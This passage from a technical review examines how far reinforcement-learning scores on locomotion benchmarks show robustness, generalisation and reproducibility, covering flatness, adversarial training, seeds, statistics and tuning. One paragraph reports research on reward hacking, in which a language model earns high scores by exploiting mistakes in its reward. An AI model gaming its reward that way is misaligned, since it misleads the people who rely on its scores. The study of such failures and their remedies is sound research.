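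That product also shows that a policy can be flat for two reasons. Its gait may tolerate torque errors, or its parameters may have little effect on the torques. Only the first should help when conditions change. Lee and Yoon suggest that SAM and ordinary training practices keep the Jacobian small, but by their formula, a smaller Jacobian means that the same flat radius covers smaller torque errors. A convincing measurement would include both the flat radius and the size of the Jacobian.

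One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to use measures that rescaling cannot change. The last row of the table illustrates this. As b shrinks, the curvature along it grows, and multiplying that curvature by b² cancels the effect. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines weights and curvature in this way for a whole layer. The Fisher–Rao norm is also unchanged by rescaling. For training, *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) points to ASAM, a version of SAM that adapts the perturbation to the size of each parameter.

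Flatter models are not always better, even by measures of flatness designed to withstand rescaling. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier with and without data augmentation, SAM and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). By these measures, the models trained with such techniques were often sharper, but they also tended to classify new images more accurately and resist perturbations better, and their confidence tended to be better calibrated. Among the models trained without these techniques, flatter ones did tend to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, so the relationship depends on how the models were trained.

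Their explanation is that some functions require a sharp solution. When they moved the two classes in a simple classification problem closer together, networks that still classified every point correctly became sharper. A fast gait that depends on precise timing may also require a sharp solution. Image classification is a poor substitute for a locomotion test, but these results weaken any general rule that flatness causes robustness. They also make it risky to credit flatness whenever SAM helps, since SAM often led to sharper classifiers.

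### Tests outside locomotion

Studies in other areas measure different outcomes, so none of them confirms the result for torque noise or a heavier torso. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* comes closest because it trains agents on sequences of twenty tasks that differ in their physics, in an offset added to the observations, or in the effect of each action. The researchers measured each agent's return on the next task before the agent had trained on that task. Evolution strategies, which had the widest neighbourhoods of working policies on the simpler tasks, scored highest on this measure in 10 of 14 settings.

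They also made perturbed copies of each policy and counted how many solved both the current task and the next one. Methods with a larger share of such copies struck a better balance between learning new tasks and remembering old ones. This is a correlation, and evolution strategies differ from PPO in much more than neighbourhood width. On Brax's HalfCheetah, the reinforcement learning methods reached higher returns than evolution, even when the task never changed. The paper's explanation is that good solutions there are finely tuned, sitting on narrow peaks that gradient steps can climb but evolution strategies smooth over.

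Several recent studies apply sharpness to language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025) use the length of the gradient as a stand-in for sharpness. They give less weight to words, or parts of words, that the model is unsure about, because these tend to produce the largest gradients. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 43.0 per cent with one training set and from 41.2 to 42.3 per cent with another. The gradients also became steadier, but that is weak evidence of flatness, since the gradient is zero at the top of both sharp and broad peaks.

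Kim and colleagues applied SAM to GRPO and measured flatness directly. Adding random noise to the parameters raised the loss by 0.443 after ordinary training and by 0.060 after training with SAM. They were looking for more variety in the model's answers. Over three seeds, the share of mathematics problems that a small model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8 to 67.3 per cent, while its single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.6 to 15.2 per cent. The error margins for the 256-attempt results overlap, but the average rose in all six pairings of two models with three algorithms.

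Ackermann and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting mistakes in the reward. They penalised the squared length of the gradient, on the theory that such mistakes often form sharp peaks. In one test, a small model learned school mathematics using scores from another language model, which sometimes rewarded wrong answers. The small model's true accuracy was 20.7 per cent with no penalty, 24.2 per cent with the usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, and 41.0 per cent with the gradient penalty. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that flattening also reduces reward hacking in diffusion models and works best when applied to both the inputs and the parameters.

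In these studies, the training reward differs from the true reward, while the locomotion tests change the body or the floor. Ackermann and colleagues' theory also assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually between similar actions, which is hard to define for text. They warn that a mistaken reward could also have broad peaks, in which case seeking flatness might make reward hacking worse.

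## What does a high score show about generalisation?

A high score on Hopper, Walker2d or HalfCheetah shows that an algorithm found a good policy for one body under one set of physical conditions. It is weak evidence that the policy could withstand a push or a slippery floor, or that the algorithm would still outperform other algorithms on a slightly different body. When researchers changed the conditions, returns often fell sharply, and sometimes the ranking of algorithms changed too.

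### Training and testing on the same problem

Under the standard protocol, researchers train an agent on a task and report its return on the same task, with the same body, physics and reward. Only the start state varies, and it varies very little on Hopper and Walker2d.

In supervised learning, the test set usually contains examples the model has never seen. The generalisation gap is the average loss on those examples minus the average loss on the training examples. A model that only memorises its training examples has a large gap. Reinforcement learning has no such test by default. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) complain in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that evaluation usually measures how well an algorithm optimises a policy in a fixed environment, not how well the policy performs in new circumstances.

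Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a close equivalent. In a simulator, the random seed is the only source of noise, so they trained on one set of seeds and tested on 100 others:

gap = average return on training seeds − average return on test seeds

The researchers used two simulated arms and some simpler control problems, but none of the three locomotion tasks. One arm, Thrower, has to throw a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. Its return on new seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −53 after five and −50 after 100 (closer to zero is better). When they added four decoy boxes, a gap remained even with 100 training seeds.

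The same split would probably show almost no gap between training and test scores on Hopper. Its start states are nearly identical, and training covers thousands of them, so a policy could pass the test and still fall the first time it is pushed.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested Thrower under conditions outside its training range. When they multiplied the start state by 100, the score of the policy trained on 100 seeds dropped from −50 to −59. Adding observation noise with a variance of 0.2 lowered the same policy's score more, to −94, and reduced its lead over the policy trained on one seed from 49 points to 21. Training with varied starts evidently gave limited protection against a different kind of change.

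### Pushes and unfamiliar starts

Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the brittleness of standard policies on a narrow range of start states and early termination. They call such policies "trajectory-centric" because the policies work only near the states visited during training. Hopper's episode ends when the robot tilts slightly, so training never includes recovery from a larger tilt.

The researchers redesigned the tasks to provide that practice. They removed early termination and began some walker episodes with the body lying on the ground. For Hopper and Walker2d, they replaced the survival bonus with a penalty for being at the wrong height:

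reward = v − 3(h − h*)² − 0.1‖a‖²

where h is the torso's height and h* its desired height. They also altered masses and joint torques so that the bodies had less power to spare. The hopper learned to get up from the ground and then hop forward.

"Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control" tested robustness by pushing the hopper and walker along the direction of travel for half a second and measuring how far each one got. It compared agents trained with termination, without termination but from a narrow range of starting states, and from varied starting states. None had been pushed during training. Agents trained from varied starting states did best, and the RBF policy was more robust than the alternatives.

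However, the policy types ranked in the same order as on the standard Walker2d. On the redesigned walker, an RBF policy with 500 features did best, followed by the neural network and then the linear policy, which could get up but walked less efficiently. A standard score can therefore rank methods correctly and still greatly overstate how robust their policies are.

### Training against an adversary

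*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, which Lee and Yoon later compared with SAM. RARL treats errors in the simulated physics as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force on the foot that opposes its motion. A second agent, the adversary, learns to apply such forces and receives the negative of the first agent's reward. The adversary pushes Hopper's foot, both of Walker2d's feet, and HalfCheetah's torso and feet. Training alternates between the two agents, improving each while the other is held fixed.

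For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with ordinary TRPO. Under standard conditions, RARL's best policy scored 3,590 on Hopper, 5,854 on Walker2d and 5,444 on HalfCheetah, while TRPO's best scored 3,614, 5,418 and 5,093. When the researchers changed the torso's mass or the friction, RARL's policies performed much better than TRPO's. On Hopper, nobody could have predicted this from the standard scores, which were nearly equal.

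Later tests were less favourable to training against a single adversary. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained PPO agents against adversaries that could change each torque by up to 0.25, on a scale where the agent's own torques run from −1 to 1. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but badly against adversaries from other training runs. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a robot that learns to walk in a steady crosswind and becomes unstable when the wind stops. They propose drawing a different adversary from a small population in each episode.

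Vinitsky and colleagues also borrowed held-out tests from supervised learning. They chose the training settings using one set of masses and frictions, then tested the policies on eight new combinations in which some parts of the body had high friction and others low. The table gives average returns on these tests over ten seeds. Domain randomisation means training with a new random mass and friction in every episode.

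| | PPO | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |

Domain randomisation more than tripled PPO's return on Hopper but cut it by 35 per cent on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's training frictions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times normal, and the policy specialised in slippery floors and did worse on others. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation was the most robust method. Even the best Hopper average is less than twice the score for standing still.

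Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto's adversary may have worked better because its designers chose where it could push. This is hard to confirm because the two studies also used different base algorithms.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Packer and colleagues varied motor power, body density and friction in the Hopper and HalfCheetah tasks from Roboschool, OpenAI's collection of similar tasks. The default version fixes these values. The random version draws them for each episode from a range around the default, such as 750 to 1,250 for density, where the default is 1,000. The extreme version draws them from outside that range. An episode counts as a success if the body travels 20 metres.

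Interpolation means training and testing on the random version. Extrapolation means training on one version and testing on another, and its score is the geometric mean of the success rates in three tests: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. A complete failure in any one test therefore reduces the score to zero.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. After an initial phase, EPOpt trains only on the worst 10 per cent of episodes.

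| | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| Hopper, PPO with EPOpt | 58.6 | 80.8 | 21.4 |
| Hopper, A2C | 15.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO with EPOpt | 99.8 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| HalfCheetah, A2C | 85.1 | 92.0 | 40.5 |

On Hopper, ordinary PPO does better than EPOpt under default conditions but worse in the other two comparisons. This reversal is suggestive but uncertain, because EPOpt's default success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 points. On HalfCheetah, EPOpt does best in all three comparisons, while A2C goes from clearly worse than PPO to about equal.

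PPO's drop from 85.5 to 39.7 on Hopper means that a range of hoppers is harder for PPO to learn than a single one. It does not show a trained policy failing in new conditions, because the interpolation test uses policies trained on the random version. The researchers picked the ranges so that a PPO policy trained on the default would struggle at the edges of the random version and fail at the far corners of the extreme one. The size of PPO's losses in extrapolation therefore partly reflects their choice.

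Videos of HalfCheetah suggest why robustness can lower a score. Cheetahs trained under varied conditions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides. They ran more slowly but could recover after landing on their faces. The default score penalises the lost speed and barely rewards the ability to recover.

### Does training return select the wrong algorithm?

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) claim in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* that choosing algorithms by training return will often select the least robust one. They tested policies on all three tasks with noise in the observations, torques and physics, and with lasting changes in mass, friction, gravity and, except on HalfCheetah, wind. They trained 12 policies for each setting and ran each policy for 20 episodes per test. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of return against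 disturbance size.

The table shows how training return correlated with this measure across seven variants of PPO.

| Disturbance | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | −0.20 | −0.76 | −0.95 |
| Torque noise | −0.35 | −0.72 | −0.84 |
| Physics noise | −0.47 | −0.46 | −0.05 |
| Lasting changes | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.48 |

All 12 correlations are negative, so variants with higher training returns tended to be less robust. But each correlation comes from only seven points, so it has to exceed about 0.75 in size to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and only three do. The results are good evidence that training return is an unreliable guide to robustness, but weaker evidence that higher return generally comes with lower robustness.

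These results also concern versions of one algorithm. When Zhao and colleagues compared PPO, TRPO and DDPG, none was consistently the most robust. On Walker2d, for example, TRPO scored highest with torque noise (1,296, against 1,115 for DDPG and 846 for PPO), while PPO scored slightly higher than the other two with observation noise.

Longer training can also reduce robustness. On Walker2d, PPO's training return and robustness improved together at first, but the policy later began to overfit.

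An entropy bonus raised PPO's robustness to torque noise on Walker2d from 846 to 2,844, and shrinking the hidden layers from 64 units to 16 raised it to 1,182. No single remedy worked on every task. Training on varied physics doubled HalfCheetah's score under lasting changes, from 1,871 to 3,748, but a similar technique had hurt HalfCheetah in tests by Vinitsky and colleagues. The range of training conditions probably matters as much as the decision to vary them.

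### One body for a whole family of tasks

"Make a two-legged robot run" describes many possible problems, with different masses, floors and gravities. A benchmark picks one of them. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this task underspecification, and propose scoring an algorithm on the whole family:

overall performance = Σ sᵢ × pᵢ

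where sᵢ is the algorithm's score on variant i, and pᵢ is the importance of that variant. They train a separate policy on each variant, so their experiments test whether an algorithm's advantage carries over, not whether a finished policy does.

Suppose that a family contains a light hopper, the default hopper and a heavy one, and that two algorithms earn these returns:

| | Light | Default | Heavy | Equal-weight average |
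|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 1,200 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Algorithm B | 2,600 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,667 |

A scores 500 points more than B on the default body but averages 767 less across the family. Which one has the higher average depends on how much each body counts. If 90 per cent of the hoppers that matter have the default body and the rest are split equally between light and heavy, A averages 3,260 and B 2,950. With the rest still split equally, B averages more only when the default body's share is below about 74 per cent.

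The appendix to *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares algorithms on 120 versions of Brax's HalfCheetah, which combine five gravities, six torso masses and four levels of friction. SAC ranked first and TRPO second on both the default version and the full set, but on the full set TRPO's score was considerably lower and TD3 overtook PPO for third place. Varying the task had a larger effect in pole balancing, where four algorithms all had perfect scores on the default version but differed widely across 576 variants.

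The HalfCheetah average gives every variant equal weight, so a fifth of it comes from cheetahs running in about a fifth of Earth's gravity, which few users would want. Jayawardana and colleagues accept that the right weights depend on the application and can change the ranking. Training on 120 variants also takes 120 times as much computation as training on one, so they suggest grouping similar variants and testing one from each group.

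### The case for the standard protocol

To compare how well two algorithms climb a return landscape, a researcher should keep the landscape fixed. Changing a hopper's mass changes its landscape, so a score on a different body reflects both the quality of the optimisation and the effect of the new physics. Training and testing on the same problem is therefore a sensible design for studying step size, curvature or cliffs.

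Comparing algorithms was also the main purpose of these benchmarks. Even Rajeswaran and colleagues credit the Gym tasks with speeding up research and making comparisons objective. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper set out to expose overfitting, still defend simulators as controllable benchmarks, since different laboratories cannot test under the same real-world conditions.

This defence only covers claims about optimisation. It does not support a paper that presents a higher Walker2d score as progress towards robots that can walk outdoors. If long training makes policies more brittle, as it did in Zhao's Walker2d test, pursuing higher scores may work against that goal.

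### Tests under changed physics in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who work on robustness now routinely change the physics of these tasks, but they rarely change it in the same way.

- In *ADARL* (2025), researchers altered the lengths of the torso and foot on Hopper and Walker2d. Their method beat its strongest rival in most cases.
- In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), they trained Walker2d policies under normal physics and then scaled mass, inertia, friction and torque separately, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal.
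- In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they reused the changes in torso mass and friction from Pinto and colleagues on Hopper, to avoid picking conditions that favoured their own method.

A shared set of tests would make such results comparable. *RobustRLlib* (2026) offers 44 configurations for Hopper. One varies friction from 0.38 to 1.06 times normal, makes smaller changes to the masses and motors, and pushes the torso with a force of 119 newtons for 10 steps at a time. Some configurations instead apply the disturbance during training and test the policy under normal conditions, so they measure how robust the learning is rather than how robust the policy is.

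*Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) reports smaller losses of return than most earlier studies. The researchers trained SAC policies with four exploration methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, then raised gravity or mass by half, or doubled friction or damping. On average, the policies kept between 69 and 82 per cent of their return. In Lee and Yoon's tests on Gym's Walker2d, PPO kept only 16 per cent when the torso was made 20 per cent heavier.

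This doesn't necessarily mean newer policies are more robust. The Control Suite doesn't end episodes early, so a walker that stumbles can keep earning reward, and the hopper only had to stand. The share of return kept can also make a poor policy look better than it is, since a Gym hopper that stands still both before and after a change keeps 100 per cent of its return.

### Do simulated scores predict success on real robots?

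Nobody seems to have measured whether scores on Hopper, Walker2d or HalfCheetah predict performance on real robots. One reason to doubt that they do is that SAC beat the sine-wave controller in simulation but lost to it on Raffin and colleagues' real four-legged robot. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

A better test ranks many policies in simulation and again on hardware. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) applies this test to policies for a real robot, using MuJoCo for the simulated rankings. It proposes an estimate of worst-case performance as a better predictor of performance on hardware than ordinary simulated scores. In the three tasks, too, a good average score can hide occasional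 falls.

Most of the other evidence comes from robots that handle objects, and it is mixed. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real results for picking things up. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models on a wider set of tasks and found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58. The gap between simulation and reality was smaller on tasks with simple contact and room for error. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that simulated scores predict real performance fairly well for visual navigation but inconsistently for handling objects.

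If contact is the main difficulty, hopping and running may transfer poorly to real robots, because every stride depends on how the foot meets the ground. The three simulated bodies also cannot fall sideways, as a free-standing robot can. The physical Ant that Lupu and colleagues built avoids this mismatch. Training several algorithms on both the simulated and the real Ant would show whether they rank the same on both, at least for a close relative of these tasks.

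## Would the same algorithm win with other seeds or other code?

Only a large lead on Hopper or HalfCheetah is likely to hold up with different seeds or code. Changing the network, codebase or set of seeds can change an algorithm's score by more than the gap between it and the other algorithms. More seeds and more careful tuning make the comparison more reliable, but they can't show that a result holds beyond these tasks.

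### Networks, rewards and codebases

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained several algorithms for two million steps and changed one thing at a time. The table gives some of the final returns, averaged over five seeds. A "64, 64" network has two hidden layers of 64 units each.

| Change | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: policy network from 64, 64 to 400, 300 | 2,790 → 61 | 2,201 → −1,180 |
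| PPO: policy units from tanh to ReLU | 2,790 → 2,695 | 2,201 → 2,971 |
| TRPO: policy units from tanh to ReLU | 2,674 → 2,772 | 1,939 → 3,041 |
| TRPO: original code to rllab | 2,674 → 1,303 | 1,939 → 834 |
| TRPO: original code to OpenAI Baselines | 2,674 → 2,828 | 1,939 → 205 |

PPO performed very badly on both tasks with the larger network, probably in part because the larger network changed the step size. The KL divergence of the updates was on average 33.5 times higher than with the small network. Comparing the two networks at the same learning rate therefore also tests the effect of larger steps.

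The last two rows matter most for published comparisons. A paper would call all three versions "TRPO", but the one in Baselines scored highest on Hopper and lowest on HalfCheetah. PPO's 2,201 on HalfCheetah beats TRPO by 262 points or by 1,996, depending on the version of TRPO. Not all of this variation comes from coding details, since rllab's version used a linear value function and the others used a network.

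Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested TRPO and DDPG in other codebases. The network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, which did very badly with PPO, was clearly the best of three on HalfCheetah for both algorithms. DDPG also did much better on HalfCheetah with unscaled rewards, although two earlier papers had multiplied all rewards by 0.1 to help it. In tests by Henderson and colleagues, DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah when the multiplier was below 0.01, and the effect of rescaling also depended on whether the network used layer normalisation.

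Different implementations of the same algorithm still produce different results. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three of them beat human performance in half of their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15 per cent. The researchers traced the gaps mainly to inconsistencies in the code, much as additions to PPO's code had explained part of its lead over TRPO. They then repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, and two of the study's three outcomes flipped.

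### One algorithm, split into two groups

Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference. Islam and colleagues report the same t and p for HalfCheetah, so both papers apparently describe the same experiment. They add that the same split on Hopper gave p = 0.18, which is not significant.

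The p-value of 0.0016 looks too small. If each run counts as one observation, a random split should produce a value this small about once in 600 attempts. The test averaged over the whole course of training, and it may have treated correlated measurements from the same run as independent. The gap between the curves is real, but the p-value does not reliably indicate how often such gaps occur.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often statistical tests wrongly find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave a false positive slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, close to its nominal rate. A bootstrap test, explained below, did so about 10 per cent of the time.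 In a separate example, both tests wrongly found a difference between two sets of five DDPG runs, with p = 0.031.

A suitable test on five seeds gives false positives only slightly more often than it should. The larger danger is comparing algorithms without a test, or using selected runs. Henderson and colleagues list papers that reported only the best two, three or five runs, and Islam and colleagues found an example script in rllab that searched for the best seed.

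The reported score also depends on how the runs are summarised. In one set of TRPO runs on Hopper, Islam and colleagues got an average return of 2,021 and a maximum average return of 3,229. Published papers use both statistics as a method's score.

### Why five runs can mislead

Suppose an algorithm learns to hop in 80 per cent of its runs, scoring 3,000, and gets stuck in the other 20 per cent, scoring 500. Its true average is 2,500. A researcher runs five seeds and gets four runs at 3,000 and one at 500. The mean is 2,500, but no run scored close to that. The median is 3,000, and it would be the same if the failed run had scored 2,900.

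This researcher's sample matches the true failure rate by luck, which happens 41 per cent of the time. In 33 per cent of cases all five runs succeed and the mean is 3,000. In the remaining 26 per cent at least two fail and the mean is 2,000 or less. If two laboratories each run this algorithm on five seeds, there is a 68 per cent chance that their means differ by at least 500 points.

Real returns behave like this. The histogram of the 42 DDPG runs seemed to have two peaks, and in the random-search experiments only 20 of 100 Walker2d runs succeeded. A researcher using five seeds would have seen no successes about a third of the time.

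Researchers often summarise runs with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest. With five runs, it drops one from each end, leaving three runs with scores of 3,000. To estimate uncertainty, researchers often use the bootstrap, which draws five runs from the original five, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the summary. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval.

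| Summary | Value | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,500 | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| Median | 3,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Interquartile mean | 3,000 | 1,333 to 3,000 |

The interquartile mean doesn't show the failure, but its bootstrap interval does, because about 6 per cent of the draws contain the failed run three times or more. If all five runs had succeeded, every draw would be identical and the interval would run from 3,000 to 3,000. The bootstrap cannot include a failure that didn't occur in the original runs, which is why Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

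In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) report that DQN, an algorithm for tasks with a handful of discrete actions, failed badly in about 5 per cent of its runs on a simple navigation task. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60 per cent chance of including no such failure. Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs for trustworthy bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean, and they say that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims.

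### Intervals and profiles

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed pooling tasks to get more out of a few runs per task. The method rescales scores so that tasks are comparable, resamples runs separately within each task, and reports an interval for the interquartile mean of all the scores combined. On 26 Atari games, this gave good intervals with ten runs per game.

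That is 260 scores, whereas three locomotion tasks with five seeds each give 15. The interquartile mean drops the three lowest and three highest of those 15, so if Hopper has the lowest rescaled scores, three of its five runs are left out of the summary. Patterson and colleagues object more generally that the interquartile mean can discard the failures a user needs to know about, and they consider it most useful across large collections of tasks.

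A performance profile keeps failed runs visible by plotting, for every score τ, the fraction of runs that scored above τ. In the five-run example, the fraction is 100 per cent for τ below 500, 80 per cent from there up to 3,000, and then zero, which shows that one run in five failed. When two profiles cross, neither algorithm is better at every score, and the choice depends on whether the user cares more about typical runs or bad ones.

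Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to re-examine published algorithms with reported improvements on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks. Most did not consistently rank above the methods they were reported to beat, and many of the intervals overlapped heavily.

### How many seeds?

Power analysis calculates how many runs are needed to detect a given difference. If both algorithms have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, and the true gap between their means is Δ, then an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent level requires about

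n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

runs per algorithm. Halving the gap quadruples the runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models trained by reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one with noise added to the actions and one with noise added to the parameters. Five pilot runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was significant under the bootstrap test but not under Welch's test. By their calculation, a test with five seeds would miss a true gap of this size 51 per cent of the time, and a test with ten seeds would miss it 19 per cent of the time. They then ran ten seeds, and the difference was significant under both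 tests (p = 0.0037 for Welch's). Their calculation is for a one-sided test, which assumes that the researcher knows in advance which variant might be better. The two-sided formula above gives 12 seeds.

Small gaps between algorithms can take an impractical number of runs to confirm. PPO led TRPO by 47 points on Hopper once both had the same code-level additions. If returns varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 500, confirming that lead would take nearly 1,800 runs of each algorithm. It would be more sensible to treat the two as equal.

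The formula also needs a value for σ, which a small pilot tends to underestimate. In one example by Colas and colleagues, a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs would lead a researcher to choose 7 seeds when 17 were necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most papers use for the whole experiment. Recent papers on these tasks still use few seeds. Lee and Yoon (2025) and Huo and colleagues (2026) used five, while *ANO* and *Moments Matter* used ten.

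### Equal tuning

Seeds measure the luck of one configuration. They don't show whether a rival algorithm would have won with better settings.

Tuning also inflates scores even when it doesn't improve the algorithm. Suppose every setting of an algorithm has a true mean return of 2,500, and each measured average has a standard error of 200. The best of 10 settings will then appear to have a mean return of about 2,800, and the best of 100 about 3,000. An algorithm tuned over 100 settings will therefore appear to beat an identical one tuned over 10 by about 200 points.

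Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for every algorithm. For example, if one algorithm has one hyperparameter and another has two, the researcher should try six values for the first algorithm and six combinations for the second. The researcher should then rerun the chosen settings with fresh seeds, which removes the inflation. Trying the same number of settings still doesn't make the tuning equal, because designers know which ranges suit their own method. It may be fairer to give the older algorithm a small advantage, or to test it on a task where its own designers tuned it.

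The largest recent audit suggests that tuning deserves more of the budget than it usually gets. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded data without acting in the task. Returns varied more between settings than between seeds in 92 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. In continuous control, the best score levelled off after 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing for longer. A researcher who stops tuning when the scores stop rising may therefore publish the wrong ranking.

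Offline learning has no exploration, so these percentages need not hold for PPO or SAC on Hopper. Still, the results by Henderson and colleagues suggest a similar pattern. PPO with the large network would have performed poorly even with any plausible number of extra seeds.

### More seeds, same three tasks

Suppose that algorithm A beats B by 500 points on Hopper and 400 on Walker2d, but loses by 300 on HalfCheetah, for an average lead of 200. Unlimited seeds would make these three differences exact, but they would still be a sample of only three locomotion tasks. The 95 per cent interval for A's average lead across locomotion tasks in general would run from about −880 to 1,280, and more seeds would not narrow it.

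Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the three tasks as a random sample from a well-defined class. Researchers inherited the tasks from earlier work, and all three reward a two-dimensional figure for moving forward.

Larger collections have the same problem in a milder form. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about a quarter of the subsets of 10 datasets and about 15 per cent of the subsets of 20. Patterson and colleagues conclude that ranking algorithms on a few tasks is mostly not worth attempting, and that an explanation of why one algorithm fails is more likely to carry over. On that view, two tasks with opposite results can be more useful than ten that agree, if someone finds out why they differ.

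### How many policies, checkpoints and directions?

Claims about landscapes need the same care, but "sample size" can mean several things. An experimenter chooses a number of training runs R, a number of checkpoints C from each run, and a number of directions or updates D at each checkpoint. If the variation at each level is independent, the variance of the overall average is roughly

V_run/R + V_checkpoint/(RC) + V_update/(RCD).

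Only R is in the denominator of every term. Suppose that, on average, 5 per cent of single updates halve the return, and that this rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs and 3 between checkpoints of one run.

| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Updates per checkpoint | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
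| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

Using ten times as many updates barely reduces the error, while doubling the number of runs cuts it by nearly a third. A plot of a million averaged points around one policy describes only that policy.

How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. One policy is enough to show that cliffs can exist on Hopper, as long as the drop in return is larger than the noise. Similarly, the bent and upright hoppers that Rahn and colleagues found show that policies with equal returns can have different landscapes around them, but not how often this happens.

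Showing that something is absent takes far more runs. If n independent runs show no exception, exceptions could still occur in up to about 3/n of all runs, at 95 per cent confidence. Sullivan and colleagues plotted 18 HalfCheetah agents and found very similar landscapes, but up to about 15 per cent of seeds could still produce a different one. The same rule applies to random directions. An experimenter needs about 300 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding a feature that 1 per cent of directions reveal. Random sampling has almost no chance of finding a few steep directions among 5,000 dimensions with any realistic number of samples, so the experimenter has to look along the gradient or the leading eigenvectors instead.

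The safest way to compare two algorithms is to reduce each training run to one number, such as its average rate of harmful updates over ten checkpoints, and treat each run as one independent sample. With the variation assumed above, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points would take about 30 runs of each algorithm. Rahn and colleagues had 20 runs of each, enough to detect a difference of about 3.6 points. Pooling all 200 checkpoints of an algorithm as if they were independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

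## Would the same algorithm win if the environment were built differently?

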